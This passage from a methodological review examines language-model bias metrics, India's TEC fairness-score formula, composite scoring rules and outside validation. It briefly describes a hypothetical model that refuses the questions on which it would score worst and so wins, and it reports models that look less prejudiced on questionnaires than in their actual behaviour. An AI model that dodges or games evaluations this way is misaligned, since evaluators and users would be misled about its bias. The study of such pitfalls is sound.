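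Testing the selected prompts on new models can rule out luck, but a shared error could affect those models too. To look for such an error, the researcher could rescore the outputs with different classifiers and check how closely the bias scores follow the models' overall toxicity. The strongest support would come from an outside criterion, such as unequal treatment in a real task. If the selected prompts predicted that better than the original ones did, the selection would have improved the metric even if the correlation was inflated.

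No replication or follow-up of CAIRO seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Chandar Lab's *Publications by Abdelrahman Zayed* lists no follow-up. Zayed later co-authored *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which mentions the lack of correlation between metrics but measures bias with BBQ. The team tried BOLD and HolisticBias but set them aside because text-completion prompts do not reveal a model's reasoning, so the choice of BBQ is not evidence against CAIRO. The ten models in the original CAIRO study had at most 6 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the selected prompts would produce agreement on current models.

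### Harmonizing metrics without selecting for agreement

Researchers can make metrics more comparable by using the same groups, putting scores on the same scale, matching the sign conventions and adding test items. This is harmonization. It differs from selection, which means choosing the version that agrees best, because the reason for each change does not depend on the resulting correlation. A researcher who gives two metrics the same groups should keep that change even if the correlation falls.

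There is also a limit to how far adding items can raise the correlation between two metrics. Suppose the metrics each have a reliability of 0.5 and their true correlation is 0.60, so that they correlate at 0.30. Four times as many items would raise the reliabilities to 0.8 and the expected correlation to 0.48, but no number of items would raise the expected correlation above 0.60. Searching for the prompts that produce the most agreement can exceed that limit, because the search can also select prompts on which the metrics agree by chance.

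Harmonizing metrics can still change what they measure. Limiting HolisticBias to the groups in BOLD's gender prompts would make the two metrics easier to compare, but the comparison would no longer cover transgender people. Replacing HONEST's list of hurtful words with a toxicity classifier would give the metrics a common source of error. It therefore makes sense to report the correlation before harmonization, after it, and after any selection.

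Researchers can report results for many prompts instead of selecting the prompts that make the metrics agree. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 models on BBQ's gender questions with nine prompt formats, which differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options were labelled with upper-case or lower-case letters. For Llama 2 13B, one bias score on a scale from −100 to 100 varied by 34 points between formats. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced this to 8 points. The ranking of the models also changed with the format. Hida and colleagues share CAIRO's premise that bias scores depend heavily on the prompt, but they recommend comparing results across diverse prompts, which shows the variation that a search for agreement hides.

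In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nine bias benchmarks in a common framework. They used 54 prompt variations, made by combining a fixed set of changes, and warned that paraphrases written by language models can carry those models' own biases. This is a risk for CAIRO, whose paraphrases all come from language models.

The framework let the team change one feature at a time. In the isolated format, a model answers a question about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary. In the comparative format, it chooses between Mary and James. On a set of scenarios in which someone receives an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender preference in the isolated format but a preference for women of 0.77 (where 1 means always choosing women) in the comparative one. The benchmarks still differed after standardization. In comparative questions,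 models tended to favour women for advantages but also gave stereotypical answers on BBQ. The team had found a reason for the conflicting results, but a search for prompts that agree could have hidden the conflict.

In their audit of ten gender-bias metrics, Guey and colleagues fixed the rules for putting the scores on a common scale before they scored any model. They reported the agreement between rankings under five versions of the analysis, which used different sets of metrics or kept the signs of the scores. Kendall's W ranged from 0.05 to 0.21 and was never statistically significant. Even with only five versions to choose from, reporting only the one with the most agreement would have tripled W from the 0.07 of the main analysis.

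## How do composite formulas change the result?

Even with the metrics chosen, the formula that combines them can determine which model looks fairest and whether a system passes a test. India's national standard on AI fairness includes one such composite score. The score's inventors published the figures behind several of their results, so readers can recalculate those results and find out what drives the score.

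### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed two linked scores for systems that classify people. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, such as race or gender. For n metrics it is

Bias Index = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/n],

where d is a metric's distance from its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. This is the root mean square of the distances. The Fairness Score applies the same operation to the Bias Indexes B of all m protected attributes and subtracts the result from 1:

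Fairness Score = 1 − √[(B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₘ²)/m].

On the Adult data, census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the indexes were 0.186 for race, 0.311 for gender and 0.495 for marital status. Together they give a Fairness Score of 0.646.

Agarwal and colleagues want a single scale because different users check different metrics, which makes systems hard to compare. Many organizations that buy AI systems also lack the skills to test them, so a certificate from a neutral auditor could help. A single metric might miss a bias. Separate indexes show which attribute is affected most.

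The paper counts a system as unbiased on an attribute if the index is at most 0.1, and as fair overall if the Fairness Score is at least 0.9. It compares this tolerance with the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and says that the right tolerance depends on the use. Under the paper's procedure, auditors also check whether each metric lies within the tolerance before they calculate the composite, but the procedure doesn't specify what to do if a metric fails and the composite passes.

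### Official status

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the Department of Telecommunications, introduced its fairness standard, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023 (OpenGov Asia, *India Spearheading Innovation in Responsible AI Systems*). Under the standard, an assessor rates the risk of bias with a questionnaire, chooses metrics and thresholds, and then tests the system (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025, *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*). The standard includes a Bias Index for each protected attribute and a Fairness Score for the whole system, and it focuses on tabular data and supervised learning.

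Agarwal and Nene report in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that certification under the standard was still under discussion. They also report that a draft from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists both scores as fairness metrics for conversational AI. ITU's work-programme entry for the draft, *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020), lists it as "under study". ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026) does not include the draft among the texts that the responsible study group sent forward for approval, and the group next meets in January 2027. The scores therefore have official standing in India but apparently not yet internationally.

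Avinash Agarwal, who works for the department, co-wrote the original proposal and both later papers. The papers are well-informed accounts of the standard but not independent assessments of the formula.

### When one metric decides the score

Agarwal and colleagues used five metrics. They calculated two from the labels in the training data. Statistical parity difference is the difference between two groups' shares of favourable labels, and disparate impact is the ratio of those shares. They calculated the other three from the trained model's decisions on test data. The table breaks down two of the published indexes. The insurance data record which customers were interested in buying vehicle insurance.

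| Metric | Race, Adult data: distance from ideal | Share of squared total | Gender, insurance data: distance from ideal | Share of squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.102 | 6% | 0.034 | 2% |
| Disparate impact | 0.401 | 93% | 0.248 | 98% |
| True-positive gap | 0.005 | under 1% | 0.011 | under 1% |
| False-positive gap | 0.044 | 1% | 0.010 | under 1% |
| Average odds difference | 0.025 | under 1% | 0.001 | under 1% |
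| **Bias Index** | **0.186** | | **0.112** | |
| **Index without disparate impact** | **0.057** | | **0.019** | |

Disparate impact accounts for about 93% of the sum of squares behind the Bias Index for race in the Adult data and about 98% for gender in the insurance data. Both indexes exceed the threshold of 0.1 when disparate impact is included and fall well below 0.1 when it is left out. Agarwal and colleagues report no significant gender bias in the insurance data, noting that only disparate impact indicates any, but under their own rule the Fairness Score of 0.888 does indicate significant bias.

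Disparate impact dominates because it is a ratio. If the privileged group has a favourable rate p and the other group has a rate q, the distance of the ratio from 1 is

1 − q/p = (p − q)/p,

which is the difference between the rates divided by p. The published insurance figures imply rates of 13.8% for men and 10.4% for women. Dividing the difference of 0.034 by 0.138 gives 0.248. Squaring then makes the imbalance larger, so disparate impact counts 52 times as much as the difference between the same two rates. The formula gives every metric the same weight, but the metrics have very unequal influence.

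The result also depends on which outcome the researcher calls favourable. The shares of customers who were *not* interested are 86.2% for men and 89.6% for women, a ratio of 1.04. Using these shares would lower the index from 0.112 to 0.024, and the system would pass with the same customers and the same model.

Ratios matter when few people receive a benefit, because a difference of three percentage points can then mean that one group receives it a quarter less often. The insurance data would fail the four-fifths rule. But anyone who wants relative differences to dominate the score should choose that openly and give a reason. In this case the ratio also describes customers' expressed interest, while the model's own error rates differed by about one percentage point between men and women.

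### Overlapping and diluting metrics

Average odds difference adds no new information, because it averages the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which the index already includes. In all 15 rows of published results, its size matches the average of the other two to within rounding. If the gaps are a and b, the three metrics together contribute

a² + b² + [(a + b)/2]² = 1.25a² + 1.25b² + 0.5ab.

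The overlap gives both gaps extra weight and adds a term that depends on their signs. Two gaps of 0.10 in the same direction contribute 0.03, while gaps of 0.10 in opposite directions contribute 0.02. The index therefore gives a worse score to a system that accepts more men among both qualified and unqualified applicants than to one that accepts more qualified men and fewer unqualified men. Nobody seems to have chosen this ranking deliberately, though it might be defensible.

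Metrics with ideal values can instead hide a gap. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on German credit records and another after balancing the records so that men and women had the same share of good credit ratings.

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.085 | 0 |
| Disparate impact | 0.882 | 1 |
| True-positive gap | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| False-positive gap | 0.133 | 0.167 |
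| Average odds difference | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| Bias Index | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| Index from the two error gaps alone | 0.106 | 0.134 |

Balancing moved the system from just above the threshold to below it, although both error gaps grew. The two training-data metrics reached their ideal values because the researchers had resampled the data to produce those values. Average odds difference also improved, because the true-positive gap changed direction and partly cancelled the false-positive gap. When calculated from the two error gaps alone, the index worsens from 0.106 to 0.134.

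These changes could be due to chance. The original dataset has 1,000 people, so a 15% test set has about 150, and the published table gives no confidence intervals. A larger test set would not change the arithmetic, however. If the false-positive gap is the only problem, the index is half of that gap, so a system can have a gap of 20 percentage points and still meet the threshold. On data with acceptance rates like those in the insurance case, a difference of about 3 points in the training labels is enough to fail.

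Dilution also happens between protected attributes. After Agarwal and colleagues balanced the Adult data for marital status, the indexes were 0.165 for race, 0.069 for gender and 0.063 for marital status. The Fairness Score was 0.891, just short of a pass. If they had tested a fourth attribute and found an index of 0.05, the score would have risen to 0.902 and the system would have counted as fair overall, with the same racial bias as before.

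### The choice of reference point

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a software tool built for the TEC standard. Its dashboard takes users through the three steps and produces a report for certification. The tool's formula for the Bias Index subtracts the metrics of a baseline model trained to be fair, whereas the original formula subtracts ideal values.

They tested the tool on the COMPAS records with a baseline model, a model with racial bias and a model with gender bias. They published five metrics for each, from which both versions of the index can be calculated:

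| Model | Distance from the baseline | Distance from ideal values |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ("fair") | 0 | 0.38 |
| Racial bias | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gender bias | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The baseline model is perfect by definition when bias is measured from the baseline, but it is about twice as biased as the model with racial bias when bias is measured from ideal values. The model with racial bias has smaller gaps on all five metrics. Some of the published figures may be wrong, because the equalized-odds metric and the average odds difference are the same size in the table, although the paper's definition makes the first at least twice the size of the second. Even if those figures are wrong, an auditor who used a poor baseline would give better scores to systems that share the baseline's faults.

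The tool also inverts the disparate-impact ratio, dividing the privileged group's rate by the other group's. For race in the Adult data, this changes the ratio from 0.60 to 1.67 and raises the index from 0.186 to 0.304. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off*, use the smaller of the two ratios, so the result doesn't depend on which group comes first.

### Four rules and three winners

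The invented scores below show how the choice of formula can change how models rank. Each score is the size of a model's bias on one metric, and zero is ideal.

| Model | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Four common rules turn each row into a single number:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
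| Mean of standardized scores | −0.05 | −0.62 | 0.67 | Y |
| Root mean square | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Y |
| Worst case (largest score) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Z |
| Mean rank | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | X |

X has the best mean rank because it beats Y by 0.01 on each of metrics A and B. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so these small leads count as much as large ones, and X's very poor score on metric C lowers its rank there by only two places. Z has the best worst-case score because none of its scores is above 0.20, although it is far more biased than the others on two of the three metrics. Y wins under the remaining rules because it is close to the best model on every metric.

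A metric's units can affect which model wins. If metric C were reported in units ten times larger, its scores would be 0.040, 0.022 and 0.020. X would then win on the root mean square (0.040 against 0.043 for Y) and on the worst case (0.04 against 0.05), although no model had changed. Changing the units doesn't affect standardized scores or ranks.

Zhang and colleagues instead convert each metric to a range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best value. But a common range does not guarantee equal influence. The difference between the groups' rates and their ratio both already run from 0 to 1, so the conversion at most reverses their direction. The insurance system would score 0.97 on the difference and 0.75 on the ratio, and the ratio would still dominate.

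Standardizing solves the problem of units but makes each model's score depend on the other models on the panel. If Z withdraws, the mean of standardized scores is −0.33 for X and 0.33 for Y, so X wins. Mean ranks also depend on the panel. If two new models join that are worse than all the others on metrics A and B but lie between Y and X on metric C, X's mean rank becomes 2.33 and Y moves ahead with 2.00. A developer could in principle improve a model's position by entering chosen competitors. The root mean square and the worst case do not have this problem, because they use only the model's own scores.

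**Compensation.** A plain average lets good scores make up for a bad one, taking the worst score does not, and the root mean square lies between them. All three belong to one family of formulas, which raise each score to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. The plain average has p = 1, the root mean square has p = 2, and the composite approaches the largest score, which is the worst one, as p grows. In the example, Y stays ahead of Z until p reaches about 11.5.

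How much a good score on one metric should offset a bad score on another depends partly on values, especially if the composite is formative. A bank that must not discriminate on any protected attribute has reason to look at the worst case, while averaging makes more sense for a researcher who regards the metrics as noisy measurements of one bias.

Suppose Z favours women on metric B and all other scores in the table are in favour of men. If a researcher averages the scores with their signs, Z gets (0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20)/3, or 0.07, which is better than 0.11 for Y and 0.16 for X. If the researcher ignores the signs, Z has the worst average, 0.20. Scores with opposite signs also cancel in real audits. Squaring the scores prevents this but hides which group the model favours.

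Each model has the same score on metric A as on metric B. If an auditor discovers that these are one metric under two names and removes B, all three models tie with a mean rank of 2, so X won only because the composite double-counted that metric.

### Missing scores and refusals

Now suppose X refuses to answer the questions in metric C, on which it would have scored 0.40. If the researcher averages over the remaining metrics, X's root mean square falls from 0.23 to 0.04 and X wins easily. X also wins if the researcher counts the refusal as zero bias, substitutes the other two models' average score, or drops metric C for everyone. Under all four methods, X benefits from not answering the questions on which it would have been most biased.

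One alternative is to report a range. If scores on metric C can run from 0 to 1, X's root mean square is between 0.03 and 0.58, which does not show whether X is better or worse than Y.

The procedure of Agarwal and colleagues has a similar gap. If a developer does not share the training data, the auditor skips the two metrics that require it. The insurance system's index would then be 0.009 instead of 0.112, and the system would pass with a Fairness Score of 0.991 instead of failing with 0.888. Agarwal and colleagues require the certificate to mention the missing checks, and they ask for a nearly unbiased test set in such cases. But this example shows that the Fairness Score cannot be used to compare systems when the metrics differ, although they write that it can.

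### Sensitivity to weights and random error

In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher recalculates a composite with other reasonable choices, such as different weights, and records how much the results change. In the example, suppose metric C has weight w and A and B share the rest equally. With a weighted root mean square, Y is the best model for any w between about 1% and 82%. With a weighted mean rank, X wins if w is below 50% and Z wins if it is above. At exactly 50% all three models tie, so Y never wins outright.

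So the choice of rule matters more here than the choice of weights. A researcher who varied only the weights would find Y's lead very stable under a root mean square, but would conclude under a mean rank that Y could not be the best model. A useful analysis varies the rule, the weights, the set of metrics and the treatment of missing scores together, because their effects can depend on each other.

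Random error also affects the rules differently. A worst-case score uses only the largest measured score, so it tends to select a metric whose error was upward. If each score in the table has a standard error of 0.03, Z's largest measured score will average about 0.225, because any of its three scores could come out above the true value of 0.20. Y has only one high score, so its largest measured score will average about 0.22. Y would therefore look slightly better on average, even though Z's true worst-case score is better.

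Squaring, like taking absolute values, makes random error look like bias. In the earlier example of a hiring tool tested on 50 qualified applicants per group, an unbiased tool's measured gap had a standard error of 0.1. If every metric in a Bias Index were a gap with that much error, an unbiased system's squared index would average 0.01. The index itself would typically be close to 0.1, so whether the system passed would depend largely on chance. With 500 people per group, the typical index would be about 0.03.

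Nishpaksh calculates 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test data. Comparing the index with a pass mark also requires an interval for the index itself. Combining the separate metrics' intervals does not provide one, because the same people affect several metrics at once. The auditor has to resample people and recalculate all the metrics and the index on each new sample. If the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.13, the data do not show whether the system meets a threshold of 0.1.

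### What to publish beside a composite

Readers can check a composite only if they have the parts. A publisher should therefore provide:

- **The components.** Every metric's score with its sign, its ideal value, the data it comes from, the number of usable answers and the refusal rate. These would reveal that the balanced German credit system has a false-positive gap of 0.167.
- **The weights and actual shares.** The nominal weight of disparate impact in the Bias Index is 20%, but its share of the squared total in the insurance case is 98%.
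- **The correlations between metrics.** In the invented table, metrics A and B correlate at 1, which should prompt someone to ask whether they are duplicates. The definitions belong beside the correlations, since an overlap such as that of average odds difference is easiest to see in the formulas.
- **The intervals.** Each composite needs one, and so does the difference between any two models in a ranking. If the models answered the same items, resampling those items for both models at once gives the interval for the difference.
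- **The ranking under other rules.** Across the four rules in the example, Y is always first or second, while X and Z each range from first to last. A buyer could reasonably prefer Y on this evidence, but would have no basis for choosing between X and Z without deciding whether one large bias is worse than several moderate ones.

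## What outside evidence can validate a combined score?

Readers can learn how a composite works from its components, weights and intervals, but not whether it measures bias. Alpha, factor loadings and correlations between metrics are all calculated from the metrics' own scores, so an error shared by the whole set affects these statistics too. An outside measure can reveal that error if its own errors have other causes.

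In the earlier example, set A had a higher alpha than set B, but its average correlated less closely with the construct (0.68 against 0.82) because of a large shared error. Suppose an outside measure correlates with the construct at 0.8 and shares no errors with either set. It will correlate with set A's average at 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54 and with set B's at 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.65, correctly ranking set B higher. The researcher can rank the sets without knowing the 0.8, because it lowers both correlations by the same factor.

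This works only if the outside measure's errors are separate from the metrics' errors. If it were built like a set A metric, with the same flawed scorer, it would correlate at 0.86 with set A's average but only 0.52 with set B's.

Outside evidence can come from the decisions a model makes, from models with a known amount of bias, or from people's judgments.

### Do bias metrics predict unequal decisions?

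A metric has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters in its own right, such as who gets a job interview. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested bias metrics for this with ten language models and two tasks. In the first, the models scored résumés for four jobs, with names that suggested a candidate's gender and race. In the second, they graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The team then simulated many rounds of selection that chose only the highest-scoring candidates, and measured the gaps between groups in selection rates and true-positive rates.

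They compared these gaps with four bias metrics. One is the difference between two groups' average scores. Two, Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance, measure how far apart the groups' score distributions are. The fourth, rank-biserial correlation, pairs every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B. It is the share of pairs in which the model scores the group A candidate higher, minus the share in which it scores the group B candidate higher. The table shows how each metric correlated with the gaps.

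| Metric | Résumés: selection-rate gap | Résumés: true-positive gap | Essays: selection-rate gap | Essays: true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average score gap predicted selection very well for essays and hardly at all for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the résumé scores were heavily skewed and had extreme outliers. Suppose three candidates from group A score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30, and three from group B all score 0.73. Both groups average 0.73, so the average score gap is zero, but if two candidates are selected, both come from group A. The rank-biserial correlation is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33, which indicates an advantage for group A.

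The success of the rank-biserial correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the selection uses the same ranking that the metric summarizes, so some agreement follows from the formulas. The 280 data points in the résumé correlations, one for each combination of model, job and group, also come from only ten models.

When the team used the metrics to rank the models, the average gap and the earth mover's distance matched the true ranking equally well at every cutoff. The two metrics probably ranked the models almost identically, so checking whether they agreed would not have revealed that, on résumés, both often placed more biased models among the fairer ones.

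### Agreement without prediction

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gives a clearer example of tests that correlate as expected but fail to predict behaviour. The study gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. The scores showed all three relations predicted by theory and earlier research on people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) correlated with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism correlated with concern for fairness at −0.37. Such correlations usually count as evidence of convergent validity.

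The researchers then compared the scores with what 16 of the models did in ordinary tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, and counted words from five categories, such as leadership or warmth. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to white and Black users. They measured racism as the difference between the two groups' recommended neighbourhoods on an index of income, employment and similar conditions.

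Scores on the sexism and racism tests had weak to strong negative correlations with the matching behaviour, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more biased behaviour. The correlations for moral values were negative or weakly positive.

Random error cannot produce a consistent negative relation. Random error was also fairly small in the letters task, where the published variation between runs implies a reliability of about 0.8 for the average of five runs.

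Averaging the two questionnaires would produce a score that is more reliable than either one but also more misleading. Their correlation of 0.47 gives an alpha of 0.64, which is above the 0.60 threshold that some researchers use. If each questionnaire correlated at −0.40 with an outcome, their average would correlate with it at −0.47.

The researchers suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. Since both questionnaires contain such statements, safeguards could also explain part of the agreement between their scores. The behaviour scores offer slight support for this, since sexism in the letters and racism in the housing advice have a rank correlation of only about 0.10 by the published figures. With only 16 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6.

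Capability may also contribute to the gap, because a model has to know which neighbourhoods are prosperous before it can steer anyone away from them. The gap was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it grew steadily from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion one. The smallest models may know too little to discriminate. That matters when measuring racism as an attitude, but it makes no difference to a Black user who receives worse advice.

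### Association and unequal performance

Doubts about whether bias metrics predict system performance go back to older metrics. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between gender bias in word embeddings and how well systems identified whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about men and women. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that even this comparison covers only how systems handle text about women, and that testing how well systems work for women would require text that women wrote.

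They use a thought experiment to argue that these two properties can be independent. Northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners each use the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern" in a quarter of their expressions of sentiment, while northerners never use it. A system that classifies sentiment learns that "northern" is negative, which looks like a bias against northerners. Removing the association doesn't help the system classify northerners' own texts, and it makes the system misclassify southerners' texts more often.

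Cabello and colleagues conclude that reducing an association helps a group's members as users only if those members use the words for their own group more often than others do, or differently. They cite evidence that people often talk more about other groups. Reclaimed slurs are an exception.

They also compared three measures of association between gender and occupations with two measures of unequal performance in 13 models. The performance measures show how much better a model predicts the words one gender chooses to fill a blank in a sentence. The team reported the direction of each correlation but not its size, and concluded that the two kinds of measure are unrelated. The absolute values of their published scores give rank correlations between −0.25 and 0.32 for five of the six pairs, which fits that conclusion. The sixth correlation is 0.71. If all six pairs were unrelated, at least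 one correlation would be that far from zero only about 4% of the time. The thought experiment shows that the two kinds of measure can be independent, but the data do not establish that they are in real models.

### Does the score follow a known bias?

Researchers can create the bias themselves instead of searching for a criterion. They train several versions of one model with increasing amounts of bias and check whether the score rises with the bias. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, did this with two language models, BERT and ALBERT. They collected 2 million sentences about men and 2 million about women from news articles, then trained 11 versions of each model on mixtures that ranged from only sentences about women to only sentences about men in steps of 10%. They repeated this with sentences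 from books.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers had the models fill in the blank in sentences such as "___ is a writer". Models trained on more sentences about men gave "he" a higher probability, while those trained on an even mixture gave "he" and "she" about the same probability.

The table shows how closely five metrics followed the mixture. The last two columns compare four of the metrics with human judgments of individual sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

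| Metric | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books | Human judgments, BERT | Human judgments, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based score | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 | – | – |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

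AUL and AULA, which Kaneko and Bollegala had proposed in an earlier paper, did best. Both score whole sentences without hiding any words. But even the highest correlation, 0.60, is modest for a bias that the researchers controlled directly, and with 11 versions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9.

The low values have a less damaging explanation. The training changed how often a model predicts men, whereas CrowS-Pairs counts stereotypes, which concern both genders. Given one sentence pair about a nurse and one about a doctor, a model trained only on men may assign "he" the higher probability in both. It would then choose the stereotype only for the doctor and score 50%, the same as an unbiased model. The experiment therefore shows that CrowS-Pairs is a poor measure of which gender a model predicts more often, but it leaves open how well CrowS-Pairs measures stereotyping.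 To test that, the added sentences would have to contain stereotypes.

Kaneko and colleagues point out that researchers can choose the training to match their definition of bias. Recent studies use similar designs for other purposes. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from two models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, is evasive about topics sensitive in China. As DeepSeek-R1's share of the answers rose from 25% to 100%, two measures of slant rose steadily. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) trained one version of a model on harmful text and one on harmless text, then merged them in five proportions, which takes little compute and creates intermediate cases.

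Validating a composite score also requires a control series. Suppose a researcher makes one series of models increasingly hostile to women and another increasingly hostile to everyone. A valid measure of gender bias should rise in the first series and stay level in the second. If it rises by 0.30 in the first and 0.20 in the second, much of what it measures is general hostility. Correlations across existing models separate the two less clearly, because the more hostile models may also be the more biased ones.

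These experiments also ease the shortage of models, since a researcher can train as many versions as the budget allows. But all the versions come from one model, and a bias added on purpose may differ from one learned from ordinary text. A combined score that tracks the added bias perfectly could still rank unrelated models badly.

### What can people's judgments add?

The human judgments in the table come from people who marked sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs as stereotypical or not. On BERT, comparing the metrics with these judgments put the four metrics in the same order as the training experiment did. On ALBERT, only StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs changed places. Two quite different kinds of outside evidence therefore produced similar rankings, though of only four metrics. StereoSet's 0.45 on BERT is slightly worse than chance.

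But these people judged sentences, not models. To validate a ranking, raters would have to read outputs from different models, with the models' names hidden, and judge how unequally each model treats the groups. Raters would probably disagree often, but their average judgment can still be reliable. If the judgments of two raters correlate at 0.2 across models, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 16 raters a reliability of 0.8.

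Averaging would not remove a prejudice or blind spot that most raters share, so it makes sense to include people from the affected groups and to report their ratings separately. People who have experienced a stereotype may recognize a hostile implication that others miss. They can also supply test material. Felkner and colleagues, for example, tested stereotypes drawn from a survey of LGBTQ+ people.

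Some biases cannot be detected from individual decisions. If a hiring tool accepts 30% of men and 20% of women, neither a rejected woman looking at her own case nor an expert reading a few decisions can tell whether the tool is biased. Human judgment is better suited to checking how a model depicts groups than how it distributes opportunities, which is better checked by counting outcomes.

### Agreement with old metrics or prediction of behaviour

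Developers often support a new metric by showing that it agrees with existing ones. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiasLens, which finds patterns in a model's internal activity that represent concepts such as "doctor", "male" and "female". Its bias score is the absolute difference between how similar "doctor" is to "male" and how similar it is to "female". The paper presents strong agreement with traditional metrics (Spearman correlations above 0.85) as evidence for the method.

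The full results are more mixed. Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with four output-based metrics on three models. Of the 12 correlations, four exceed 0.85, but the average is 0.43 and the lowest is −0.94. Each correlation is across six topics in customer and film reviews, such as food and service, within one model, so the results provide little information about social groups and none about how BiasLens would rank models. With six topics, a correlation of at least 0.94 in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so both the high values and the −0.94 probably reflect real connections.

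Gao and colleagues treat high correlations as evidence that BiasLens is valid, and they interpret a weaker conflict with one metric as a sign that it balances different fairness signals. If both results count in favour of BiasLens, it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) tested whether their metric, RPAM, predicts what a model writes. RPAM puts a word into a short template, records the probability that the model continues with each word on a list, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. To measure how strongly the model associates a word with pleasantness, RPAM compares the probability shares of pleasant and unpleasant continuations.

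The team then asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 398 words, and RPAM correlated with the ratings at 0.73. They also had two other models classify film reviews as positive or negative. RPAM matched the classifications with F1 scores of 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 trained on such reviews. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and random guesses would score 0.5.

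This is a better kind of evidence because RPAM could have failed. But human ratings of the same words and reviews, which can be collected without looking inside the models, predicted the models' outputs at least as well, at 0.89, 0.93 and 0.92. A harder test would be to predict where a model departs from human opinion. The words and reviews were also mostly unrelated to social groups, and with only three models, Hodel and colleagues could not test whether RPAM ranks models by bias.

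### Does the composite beat its best component?

A composite that predicts behaviour may still be unnecessary if one of its metrics predicts that behaviour equally well. To find out, a researcher can divide the models into two panels, keeping each model family within one panel. On the first panel, the researcher fixes the composite's formula and identifies the single metric that best predicts the behaviour. On the second, the researcher compares how well the composite and that metric predict the behaviour, and resamples whole families to get an interval for the difference.

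The composite's weights and the best single metric both have to be chosen using the first panel, to avoid the circular analysis described earlier. Fitting the weights to the second panel would favour the composite, and picking the best metric there would favour the single metric.

The second panel has to be large because a composite and its components are highly correlated. The table gives the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the composite's advantage at the 5% significance level. It uses the earlier sets of metrics, in which each metric has a correlation of 0.63 with the construct.

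| Composite | Criterion correlates with construct at 0.8 | Criterion correlates with construct at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten metrics from set B | about 50 | about 120 |
| Three metrics from set B | about 100 | about 230 |
| Three metrics from set A | about 550 | about 1,150 |

The questionnaire study had 16 models with behaviour scores, and Desai and colleagues' panel had 53 models from 31 families. With panels this small, only a composite with a large advantage would have a good chance of passing this test today. Failing to find an advantage on a small panel is weak evidence that none exists, but it leaves the composite's developer without evidence that combining the metrics helped.

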